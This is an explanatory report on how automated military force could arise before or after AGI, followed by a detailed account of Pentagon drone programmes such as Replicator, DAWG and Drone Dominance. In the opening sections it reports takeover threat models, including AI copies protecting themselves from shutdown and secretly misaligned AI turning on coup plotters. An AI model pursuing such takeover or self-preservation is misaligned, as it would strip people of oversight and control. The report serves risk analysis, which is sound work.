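# Military automation before AGI and robot production after it: two routes to dangerous automated force

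## What are the two routes to automated force?

Automated force is military power that takes few or no people to use, such as drones that find and attack targets by themselves or robots that can occupy a building. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI are interested in it because software alone cannot hold ground or put down a revolt, but an AI system commanding enough machines could, as could a few people who controlled such a system. Automated force could arise by two routes, which differ in whether the machines arrive before or after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. On the pre-AGI route, militaries automate their own forces before AGI exists, and an AI system or a small group later misuses those forces or takes them over. On the post-AGI route, AGI comes first, and AI-directed industry then builds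 enough robots that they amount to military force or their controller can convert them into it.

### Why dependence on people restrains power

Even dictators rely on other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, builds on this point. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation focused on the transition to advanced AI. An army spreads military power across its soldiers, a civil service spreads administrative power across its staff, and the economy depends on workers who can walk out. Anyone who plans a coup has to persuade enough of these people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. The study describes human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history.

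The check is far from perfect. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Mature democracies rarely see even an attempt. The study attributes this to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting their comrades to be loyal too. Replacing soldiers with machines that obey one person would remove both the loyalty and the expectation, and because a few battalions can be enough, a plotter would not need to automate the whole army.

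Workers outside the army have similar leverage. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of farming. Tractors and combine harvesters have raised yields enormously, but if nobody could do any farm work, output would still fall to zero, as it would have in the year 1000. She argues that the same is true of every major sector of the economy. A general strike could therefore still hurt a new regime, however many machines the country owns. Strikes would begin to lose this power once machines could produce something without any human labour, even if very little, a threshold Cotra calls adequacy.

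An AI system that sought power would run into the same dependence. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces. The estimate comes from a simplified model in which such a system appears around 2036, so it is better read as an illustration of scale than as a forecast. But the copies would run on servers, which people can unplug. Karnofsky concedes that this would make things harder for the AIs, though he expects a large enough population of them to find a way to protect itself from shutdown. The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that AI needs electricity constantly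 and humans do not, so an AI that cannot replace the people who run the grid stays vulnerable to them.

RAND, a US policy research institute, identified a similar condition in a May 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, the study's requirements include the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems (machinery under computer control) and to operate without human maintainers. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist is sceptical and ranks pandemics and nuclear war as more tangible concerns.

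Causing human extinction is harder than taking over, though. In an earlier post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says it is plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control of it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. A ruler who depends on people to run a power station is restrained only while they are free to stop running it. Armed machines could take that freedom away long before any machine could do their jobs.

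### AGI, takeover and coup

Definitions of AGI differ, and the line between the two routes depends on which one is used. OpenAI's definition is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which, read literally, includes physical jobs. Wikipedia's covers only cognitive tasks. Cotra quotes both in her January 2026 Planned Obsolescence post, which responds to writer Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI already. She disagreed because the model could not do some useful cognitive jobs, such as managing a profitable vending machine, but she also thought the disagreement was not worth much argument. The competitive-cost definition covers only cognitive work. An AI could meet it before any robots were built, so the post-AGI route includes a stage for building them.

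Cotra's preferred milestone is self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough robots, factories, mines and power plants to maintain and expand themselves without human labour. Her test is whether the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. This milestone comes later than AGI on almost any definition, because people must have put AI to work throughout the physical economy, not just built a model capable of that work.

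A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. This report uses "takeover" to mean that misaligned AI systems seize lasting control over a state or the world, and "AI-enabled coup" to mean that people use AI to seize control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes the same distinction between AI takeover and human takeover. Both differ from "loss of control", a phrase common in policy documents, which is broader because an AI could escape control without ruling anything. The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses that phrase for scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, according to a summary by the law blog Inside Privacy.

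A coup could turn into an AI takeover. Forethought considers a case in which plotters use secretly misaligned AI systems. The coup succeeds for a while, and then the AI systems remove the plotters. The same machines would serve either purpose, so the distinction between a coup and a takeover matters less for automated force than one might expect.

### The two routes side by side

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions the two routes together, though they have little in common: hostile actors might take control of an existing automated military, or a non-state actor might even build a new one from scratch.

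| | Pre-AGI route | Post-AGI route |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds the machines? | Arms manufacturers, to military orders | AI-directed factories, increasingly staffed by robots |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, through defence budgets | Investors and customers at first, then the industry's own earnings |
| What are they for? | Fighting | Mostly civilian work, unless rivalry turns production towards weapons |
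| What must go wrong? | Control passes to a misaligned AI or to a small group | The AI that directs industry is misaligned, or answers to a small group, and nobody stops the build-out in time |
| What limits the speed? | Budgets, contracts, testing and commanders' trust | Robot skill, materials, energy, and how fast factories can make more factories |

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a scenario for how the pre-AGI route could begin. Militaries buy drones to spare their own soldiers. Human operators command the fleets remotely at first, but as AI gets better at handling many drones at once, almost all control passes to the software. No single step looks like a decision to give up control of the army. The scenario ends with automated defences escalating against each other rather than with anyone seizing power, so it supports only the first half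 of the route, in which armies automate. The second half, in which somebody takes control of the automated forces, needs other arguments.

Procurement slows this route down. Speaking about military AI in 2026, General Dan Caine named the US government's purchasing system as an obstacle and said, "We have to write better contracts," according to The Record. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks the contest between the United States and China is over which military's organisational culture can successfully adopt AI, according to the summary of his interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

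The post-AGI route would start in industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, described one version in another interview, also summarised by Rodriguez. A data centre full of superintelligent AI (AI well beyond human ability) directs robots of roughly today's quality as they weld, screw and build. As an intermediate step, the AI might coach unskilled human workers through construction tasks over their phones. The robots also build more robots. If robots and automated factories can build more of themselves, and each round of production enlarges the next, the growth of physical production accelerates. This is called an industrial explosion, and its pace depends on the robot doubling time, the time it takes for the stock of robots and other automated machinery to double.

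These machines could become weapons after they leave the factory. RAND has raised the possibility that millions of robots in ordinary use are "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", though it also expects robots to bring more benefit than risk in most contexts. Warehouse robots would make poor soldiers. A large robot workforce would probably have more military value in manufacturing, since whoever commanded the factories could switch them to making drones.

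Some arguments that an AI could take over depend on neither route. In these, the AI wins through persuasion, cyber operations or human accomplices, so it would not need an army at the outset.

### What "military automation" runs together

When people say that armies are automating, they can mean that armies own more uncrewed machines, that the machines make more decisions by themselves, or that supply and repair need fewer people. Each of these can change without the others, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

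The number of weapons a country has is the easiest measure to observe but the least useful for judging who holds power. A country with a million remotely piloted drones still needs many pilots, and they can refuse orders just as riflemen can.

Autonomy, the amount that machines decide alone, is older than the current debate suggests. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a primer of March 2026, gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships. If too many missiles approach at once, the operator can switch on an algorithm that picks the targets and shoots. Radar-hunting missiles are more autonomous in one respect, since no human supervises them after launch. The missile flies a certain distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, even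 if the radar is on a hospital roof. Neither weapon could help anyone rule a country, because each decides alone only for seconds or minutes, within a narrow task, after a person has chosen to use it.

Counting the humans "in the loop" is therefore a poor way to measure autonomy. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a law article about the US Department of Defense, argues that what matters most is how much control people retain over a system, wherever they sit in relation to a decision. David Deptula, who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the distinction to watch is between AI that supports the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) and AI that controls it. AI can move from supporting the kill chain to controlling it without any change of policy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which favours bringing AI into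 military command, warns that events could move so fast that the human in the loop does little more than click "accept, accept, accept". The army would still formally be under human control, but its officers would have lost most of their practical chance to refuse.

Supply and repair attract less attention, but people remain hardest to replace there. The summary of the Scharre interview describes physical warfare as bound by logistics, unlike cyberwarfare. Estimates differ on how many people a machine economy would still need. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate, Cotra raised the possibility of a few thousand humans filling the gaps around millions of robots. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, thought it would take at least millions of people because the leftover jobs are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of the work that its robots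 cannot do, that person has to be in Chile. He also doubted that machines would have the unwritten know-how of workers such as the technicians who keep Taiwan's chip factories running. Both were discussing the whole economy, but an army gets its fuel, spare parts and electronics from that economy, so it depends on those workers too.

Which of these matters most depends on how long the force has to last. A coup can be over in days, so a plotter might need only autonomous machines and the ammunition and charged batteries already in depots. Holding power for years requires continuing supplies, and therefore either self-sufficient AI or people the new rulers can compel to work.

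### AGI first, then the armies

In a mix of the two routes, AGI arrives first and existing militaries then use it to automate quickly. The buyers and purpose are the same as in the pre-AGI route, but automation is faster because AI does the research and design.

Many arguments that seem to be about military automation before AGI actually assume that AGI comes first. Forethought's study is the clearest case. It concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, which is a higher bar than AGI. Its four military paths to a coup can read like a warning about present trends in drones, because three of them require a state that has already deployed military AI widely, but the study expects "millions of smarter-than-human AI researchers" to create the pressure to deploy. As of April 2025, it judged that military systems were neither autonomous enough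 nor common enough for a hacker to stage a coup with them. Likewise, in Karnofsky's scenario on Cold Takes, AIs operate military drones only after a company has developed human-level AI and the rest of society has adopted it.

In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects countries to put advanced AI into military and other critical systems within a few years, because any country that held back would face "complete dominance by adversaries". He also expects today's promises to keep a human in the loop to be broken, as were earlier assurances that nobody would connect AI to the internet. Cotra places wholly automated militaries later still. In her sequence of milestones on Planned Obsolescence, every country relies on one only after AI and robots outperform people throughout the production of AI, from chips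 to power plants.

The order affects which evidence is relevant. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that it might take several decades for the pace of war to approach the limits of what humans can follow. If armies keep adopting AI at their usual pace, that is a reason to expect the pre-AGI route to be slow. It is much weaker evidence about the mixed case, where research that now takes decades might take far less time and a frightened government might skip much of the testing. Today's drone stocks and procurement records are also good evidence about the pre-AGI route, but only a starting point for the mixed case.

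## What did the Pentagon's Replicator programme deliver, and what replaced it?

Replicator was the US military's attempt to get thousands of cheap autonomous machines to its forces within two years. It is useful evidence about the pre-AGI route because a rich country wanted to automate quickly and set itself a target number and a deadline.

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the programme on 28 August 2023. By August 2025, the Pentagon was to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems, which are uncrewed machines cheap enough that their user accepts losing them. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), officials drew on the example of Ukraine, which by some estimates was using up to 10,000 such systems a month against a larger army. Hicks hoped the same approach would offset China's lead in ships,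 missiles and troops. A force spread over many small machines would be harder to hit, and an enemy might have to fire an interceptor missile that cost far more than the drone it destroyed.

The Pentagon kept most details secret. It confirmed that it had chosen the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that circles an area and then dives into a target), along with three other small aircraft and some uncrewed boats. It also picked seven companies to supply software for autonomy and command. One official expected the second round of selections to focus on software that lets different machines fight together. This software matters more to who holds power than the rest of the programme does, because a swarm that coordinates itself should need far fewer pilots.

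Replicator's budget was modest. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other programmes, secured $200 million in fiscal 2024 and requested another $500 million for fiscal 2025. (The US fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year.) The three sums add up to the $1 billion that Hicks had said the programme would cost, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. For comparison, Congress gave the Defense Department about $1 trillion for fiscal 2026.

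In September 2024 the Pentagon added a second phase, Replicator 2, to defend against small drones. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved its resources into a new organisation, Joint Interagency Task Force 401. The task force announced its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026, more than 15 months after the phase began.

### Hundreds or thousands?

The exact number of machines that the first phase had produced by the deadline is secret. Even some executives whose companies had Replicator contracts told The Washington Times that they never learned the target. The usual answer is "hundreds", which the Congressional Research Service reported on the word of one former defence official, linking to a Brookings Institution panel discussion of 21 August 2025. People often credit the figure to the Research Service itself, though it made no count of its own.

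That official was probably T.S. Allen, a former director of Replicator 1, who spoke at the event. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quoted him as saying that his team had initially delivered "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and that thousands more were coming off the assembly line. The figure therefore seems to come mainly from one person, but he was well placed to know and had no obvious reason to understate his own programme's results.

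Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, reported that Allen thought the goal was on track when he left a few months before the deadline, with thousands of drones under contract. The two sides mostly disagree about whether drones under contract count towards the goal or only those fielded. Hicks had promised to field them, so if the figure of hundreds is right, the Pentagon missed that goal by a wide margin, though it may have met it if contracts for thousands are enough. According to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*, Hegseth claimed in his June 2025 testimony "enormous strides towards delivering and fielding multiple thousands", which leaves open how many had been delivered or fielded.

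The drones that did arrive seem to have been useful. Allen described an army brigade commander whose unit had no modern drones when he took over and who now ranked them among his most lethal weapons. The brigade also reported a "laundry list" of things to fix. Allen thought the military would need about ten times what Replicator had delivered.

### Why the machines came late

Software was one of the main problems. The Pentagon struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones and attack with them, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a think tank critical of US military spending. Officials also had trouble connecting the new systems to existing command networks. If this is right, the Pentagon fell furthest short on the control software, the part of Replicator that would have done most to replace people.

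Some of the hardware was also unreliable, and some cost too much or took too long to make in quantity. A few systems were unfinished, or only an idea, when officials selected them. Responsible Statecraft puts the price of a Switchblade 600 at well over $100,000, and says Ukraine pays as little as $300 for drones with the same purpose. Those drones are much less capable, so the comparison is a little unfair. Still, at the Switchblade's price, the programme's entire $1 billion would have bought fewer than 10,000 of them, with nothing left for boats or software. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, a 2026 commentary, lists nearly the same faults in similar wording, so it is probably not independent evidence.

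People in the industry disagree about what caused the manufacturing delays. Some told The Washington Times that the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that ran Replicator and buys commercial technology, had favoured start-ups whose products were still prototypes. But a former official told the paper that traditional arms companies often cannot raise production quickly, while firms backed by venture capital can. Others blamed wildfires in California, or said the existing purchasing rules made it hard to get from a signed contract to a working weapon in the time allowed.

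Politics may also have delayed the programme by some months. One former official said the Trump administration treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority" when it took office, because the programme had started under Biden. Another said DIU had to buy drones itself during the transition to make up for falling purchases by the army, navy and air force. Replicator needed the cooperation of those services, several of which had never much liked DIU.

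A delivered drone is also of limited use to a unit that has not worked out how to employ it. *Is Replicator Replicable?*, a September 2025 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, points out that the services have to change their doctrine, training, organisation, staffing and facilities before a new system is fully operational. The Congressional Research Service raised the related question for Congress of how many people it would take to operate thousands of uncrewed systems, and which other jobs those people would be taken from.

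These causes are hard to rank because most of the accounts come from anonymous officials and executives, many of whom had contracts or reputations at stake. But at least one military analyst had predicted the outcome. Bill Greenwalt told a congressional hearing in October 2023, less than two months after the announcement, that the Pentagon's purchasing system was "simply not capable of acting on the proposed timelines" except in rare cases and outside the normal budget rules.

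### The $54.6 billion request

In November 2025 the Pentagon confirmed to The Washington Times that it had moved all of Replicator to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), within US Special Operations Command. The Pentagon also played down the programme, calling it one of many cases in which the department had bypassed its purchasing system instead of fixing it.

DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much. The request for the entire Marine Corps was $57.2 billion, according to Verkkouutiset's *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran*, a Finnish news report. Task & Purpose took DAWG's 2026 figure from Pentagon budget documents. For 2027, the Congressional Research Service, working from the Pentagon's budget spreadsheets, lists $1.0 billion in ordinary annual funding and $53.6 billion in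 "mandatory" funding.

That mandatory money depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said reconciliation would give the Pentagon more freedom over when to commit the money, which suited a one-time increase in spending on a fast-changing technology. The Defense One commentary adds that DAWG had too few contracting officers, lawyers and programme managers to spend $54 billion in a year, and that reconciliation would give it up to five.

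The 240-fold rise overstates how much faster the military planned to automate. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion combines "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, maintenance and training, while the 2026 figure covered one small office. But the Congressional Research Service separately lists $2.6 billion for drones that would fly alongside crewed fighter jets, so the $53.6 billion does not include all unmanned efforts.

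It is also unclear how many machines the money would buy. At the April briefing, officials described the request as research and development funding. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told reporters that such funding can buy some equipment but does not typically pay for large quantities of any one item. Adding defences against drones brings the total request to $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

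### What Congress had approved by late 2026

As of late November 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the $54.6 billion. By mid-year, the armed services committees of both chambers and the House appropriators had backed the $1 billion in ordinary funding. The Senate's defence policy bill would also restrict DAWG's money and Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over reports that earlier laws required.

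The other $53.6 billion was much less secure because it depended on reconciliation. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reported that House appropriators had called the Pentagon's reliance on that procedure "risky and uncoordinated". The Pentagon had some reason to rely on it, since Republicans had used it a year earlier to pass roughly $150 billion for defence. But Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take over in January. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* described reconciliation as apparently at a dead end.

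In mid-November the Senate appropriators released a draft bill that would move some of this money into the ordinary budget, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for Task Force 401. If that became law, DAWG would get many times its 2026 budget but less than a tenth of what the Pentagon requested. However, no such law was close to passing. According to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the Senate had not passed any of the twelve annual spending bills, and the government was running until 11 December on a stopgap that largely kept fiscal 2026 levels. Unless the stopgap made an exception for DAWG, the group still had roughly its old budget two months into the fiscal year in which it had hoped to spend billions.

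In July 2026 Hegseth reorganised the Pentagon's drone offices again, putting DAWG, DIU and Task Force 401 under a single manager for unmanned systems. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters with its own authority to buy equipment. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives a target date of 1 October 2027 and notes that the Pentagon still needs legislation from Congress. A temporary team, Project Agincourt, is preparing for the new command. The start-up money was also to come from the doubtful reconciliation bill, as Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. The work that began as Replicator has had three institutional homes in three years, and a fourth is planned.

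### Drone Dominance

The Pentagon has delivered far more machines to its troops through a separate programme, Drone Dominance, than it is publicly known to have delivered through Replicator. The programmes are easy to confuse, partly because some accounts use "Drone Dominance" as a label for DAWG's $53.6 billion. According to Verkkouutiset, Senator Roger Wicker told a hearing that Drone Dominance buys small first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through a live video feed, while DAWG leads on larger attack drones and small uncrewed boats.

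Drone Dominance is a $1.1 billion programme built around competitions called Gauntlets. Companies bring working drones, the military tests them, and the winners get orders. Requiring working drones avoids one of Replicator's mistakes, which was to select some systems that were still only ideas. The first Gauntlet ended in March 2026 with eleven winners. In June the Pentagon announced that 30,000 drones were on their way and that it would order 60,000 more in September, according to dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More* (2026).

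Actual deliveries were smaller at that point. The Pentagon had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 further drones to the services (Edwards, 2026, *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*). By August, a component shortage was slowing deliveries from the first Gauntlet's winners (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). The second Gauntlet attracted more competitors, with 49 companies and 79 different drones in its qualifying round (Alaska Native News, 2026, *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*). The Pentagon named its winners in September and will divide orders for 60,000 drones among them.

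On 17 September Colonel Gregory Merkl, the army's director for Drone Dominance, said the army had fielded 10,000 small attack drones and was fielding another 30,000, enough for every squad. MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones* reported that the army aimed to finish by the end of that month. It is not clear how many of these drones came from the Gauntlets rather than other purchases. Merkl also said the army still had to qualify pilots at the squad level, and that soldiers needed practice flying while an enemy jams their signals.

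The Pentagon announced a second set of deliveries on 4 November 2026. It had sent more than 25,000 drone and counter-drone systems that year to US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, at a cost of about $782 million. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* lists more than 24,000 defences against drones, about 1,300 one-way attack drones and 100 uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles. The 1,300 attack drones are still probably more than Replicator had fielded by its deadline, and they went to a region where the United States had fought Iran that year.

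### From announcement to fielding

Much of the confusion about these programmes comes from adding up numbers from different stages of procurement. The Pentagon requests money, Congress may or may not appropriate it, officials sign contracts, manufacturers deliver the machines, and units field them. "Fielded" should mean that soldiers have the machines and can use them, but officials often use it interchangeably with "delivered".

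| | Requested | Appropriated | Contracted | Delivered | Fielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Replicator 1**, by August 2025 | About $1 billion, including $300 million from other programmes | $200 million for fiscal 2024; outcome of the 2025 request unclear | Thousands, according to its former director | Hundreds, according to the same person | Reportedly hundreds; exact number secret |
| **DAWG**, fiscal 2027 | $54.6 billion | No full-year funding by late November 2026 | Nothing from this request | Nothing from this request | Nothing from this request |
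| **Drone Dominance**, by September 2026 | No separate figure; programme total $1.1 billion | No separate figure | 30,000, with orders for 60,000 more to follow | A first batch plus nearly 2,000 by June | 10,000 in the army, with 30,000 more under way; may include other purchases |
| **Central Command deliveries**, 2026 | No separate figure | No separate figure; cost about $782 million | No separate figure | 1,300 attack drones, 100 vessels, 24,000 counter-drone systems | The Pentagon counts all of these as fielded |

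Replicator took two years from its announcement to deliver its first few hundred machines. Drone Dominance was much faster once it had winners. Its first Gauntlet ended in March 2026, and the army reported 10,000 drones in its units that September. Even if many of those came from other purchases, the Pentagon clearly became better at buying small drones in quantity. The army's total roughly matched the number Ukraine was already using each month in 2023, according to the estimate that inspired Replicator.

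Part of the improvement comes from buying simpler drones. A small drone with a human pilot is close to a commercial product and does not need the swarm software that held Replicator back. DAWG has returned to the harder problem of developing that software. Hurst said its staff were working with companies to test "orchestration tools for autonomy", and the Defense One commentary mentions a plan to put an AI pilot called Hivemind into LUCAS, a cheap long-range attack drone. There is little public evidence yet on whether any of this works with thousands of machines at once.

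These programmes have not yet had enough money to show how fast a military could automate if money were no obstacle. Replicator's entire budget was about 0.1% of what the Defense Department received in fiscal 2026. The DAWG request would have been large enough for a real test, but Congress has not funded it. Other money is available, and the Pentagon says it invested more than $6 billion in unmanned systems over the past year, a large sum for drones but under 1% of its budget. A war that threatened the country itself might also change the pace completely.

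The record suggests that more money could remove some of the obstacles. Larger orders would give suppliers a reason to make more components, and more funding would let DAWG hire the contracting staff it lacks. Money would help less with the swarm software, because the Pentagon was willing to pay for it under Replicator but could not find a product that worked well enough. Buying more drones has also not reduced the army's need for people so far. By September 2026 the army had nearly enough drones for every squad but was short of soldiers qualified to fly them.

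## How much military force can already act without people?

Some weapons can already find and attack targets without an operator, but no army can fight for long without people. Automation has gone furthest in missile defence and surveillance. As far as public evidence shows, it has made the least progress in supply and repair.

### Remote control and autonomy

A drone with nobody on board may still need a pilot for every movement. When Paul Scharre spoke to Rodriguez in October 2025, Ukraine's front lines had tens of thousands of drones, and people were flying most of them remotely.

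The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although it may find candidates, rank them and steer itself towards the chosen target. The operator can select a specific group, so a missile sent to attack one particular formation of tanks is semi-autonomous. The same missile would be autonomous if it were sent to destroy any tanks it came across.

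This distinction can be hard to apply, as with the Russian drone that killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* summarises a New York Times investigation in which Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators identified a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage, along with software that appeared to have picked out a target by sight, probably some propane tanks. According to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), the drone could operate without any parts for remote piloting.

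Human operators had sent the drone towards the gas station. Under the US definitions, the drone was arguably semi-autonomous if they had chosen the station as the target and left only the exact aiming point to the software. If they had sent it to find its own target, it was autonomous. Nobody can tell from the wreckage what the operators intended, and the account comes largely from one side in the war.

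### Function by function

| Function | What machines do in 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Watch the battlefield and pick out likely targets from images | Judge what the images mean, especially in unfamiliar situations |
| Choosing targets | Missile defences can do this, as can some homing missiles and probably a few drones | Select or approve most other targets |
| Steering to the target | Homing missiles and some drones guide themselves | Fly most small drones |
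| Coordinating many machines | Software can assign tasks to drones | Control most drones separately |
| Command | Suggest plans and speed up the flow of information | Set aims, give orders and authorise attacks |
| Supply | Help to plan deliveries | Move most of the goods |
| Repair | Help to organise maintenance | Carry out the repairs |

Missile defence, including guns such as the Phalanx, is the clearest case of machines choosing their own targets. Scharre says countries have had automated defences since at least the 1980s. Crews have not used the automated modes widely in war, and some uses have gone wrong. In 2003, Patriot air defence systems hit friendly forces in a couple of incidents.

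There is less evidence about weapons that choose people as targets. *What happens when war gets automated?*, a short overview by the donor-advising charity Founders Pledge, mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto soldiers' faces and then fires. The overview does not specify whether a pilot first confirms the target.

Scharre expects the largest change to come from coordination. A swarm of 10,000 cooperating drones is much more dangerous than 10,000 drones that each look for a target alone, because a swarm can attack from several directions at once and rearrange itself when it loses members. Swarms could also change how armies are organised. Armies have squads, companies and battalions mainly because no commander could give orders to 10,000 soldiers individually, and software would not have that limit. But the drones Scharre saw in Ukraine were not cooperating in any real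 way, and Replicator had trouble finding software to coordinate drones.

Arms companies sell command software that assigns tasks to drones automatically and proposes kill chains to support soldiers, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). These products complicate the definition of an autonomous weapon. A drone that attacks only the target it receives looks semi-autonomous, but if software also picked the target, possibly nobody chose it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore proposes treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

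In supply and repair, AI mostly helps with planning. The US military uses it to organise equipment maintenance and supply lines, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Moving the supplies is harder to automate. In October 2026 the army's acting secretary ordered faster work on autonomous resupply boats, to be fielded by fiscal 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The order also covers autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and systems for breaching obstacles, but not repair robots, so mechanics will probably have more machines to maintain.

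### What pushes armies towards autonomy

Jamming is the most immediate pressure to automate drones. A remote pilot needs a radio link, which the enemy can disrupt. A drone that recognises its target with an onboard computer can finish the attack after losing the link, but its operator can then no longer call off the attack.

Autonomy would also help an army that has more drones than pilots, as the US Army did in September 2026. Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, expect Russia and China to face similar pressure to automate because their working-age populations are shrinking. They also suggest that authoritarian rulers may prefer machines if they fear their own soldiers.

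The need for speed could matter more in the long run. Scharre quotes Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used "Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster. Each side might automate more than it wanted to for fear of being slower. Scharre sees a precedent in high-frequency trading, where algorithms act within milliseconds, too fast for a human to intervene.

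### What holds them back

Recognition software often fails in situations unlike those in its training data, and an enemy has reason to create such situations. Scharre thinks warning of a surprise attack is especially difficult for software, since nobody knows what the training data should look like or how to check the system's accuracy. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had a similar system, VRYAN, meant to predict an American attack from signs such as stockpiles of blood. KGB agents had an incentive to file reports whether or not they had found anything, so much of the data was bogus.

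Testing can catch some failures, but the Pentagon does not always test or monitor AI as its own guidelines recommend. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. The division that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage, but the results suggest that testing and monitoring slow automation less than the written policy implies.

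Scharre reports a strong belief among senior US officers that humans should stay "in the loop", and in 2026 the head of US Special Operations Command urged troops to be very careful about using AI to deliver lethal force. This reluctance may not last. Scharre compares it to the cavalry's lack of enthusiasm for tanks, and he expects armies to adopt whatever works in battle.

Law is a weaker restraint so far. International humanitarian law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon, but it has no detailed rules for machines that select targets. In March 2026, international forums still had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). States agreed on the basic elements of a definition that September, before a review conference scheduled for November. In the United States, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's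 annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a human to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the revision, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Kathleen Hicks, who signed it, later said that a human is always responsible for the use of force, but a commander can be responsible for a weapon in that sense without choosing any of its targets.

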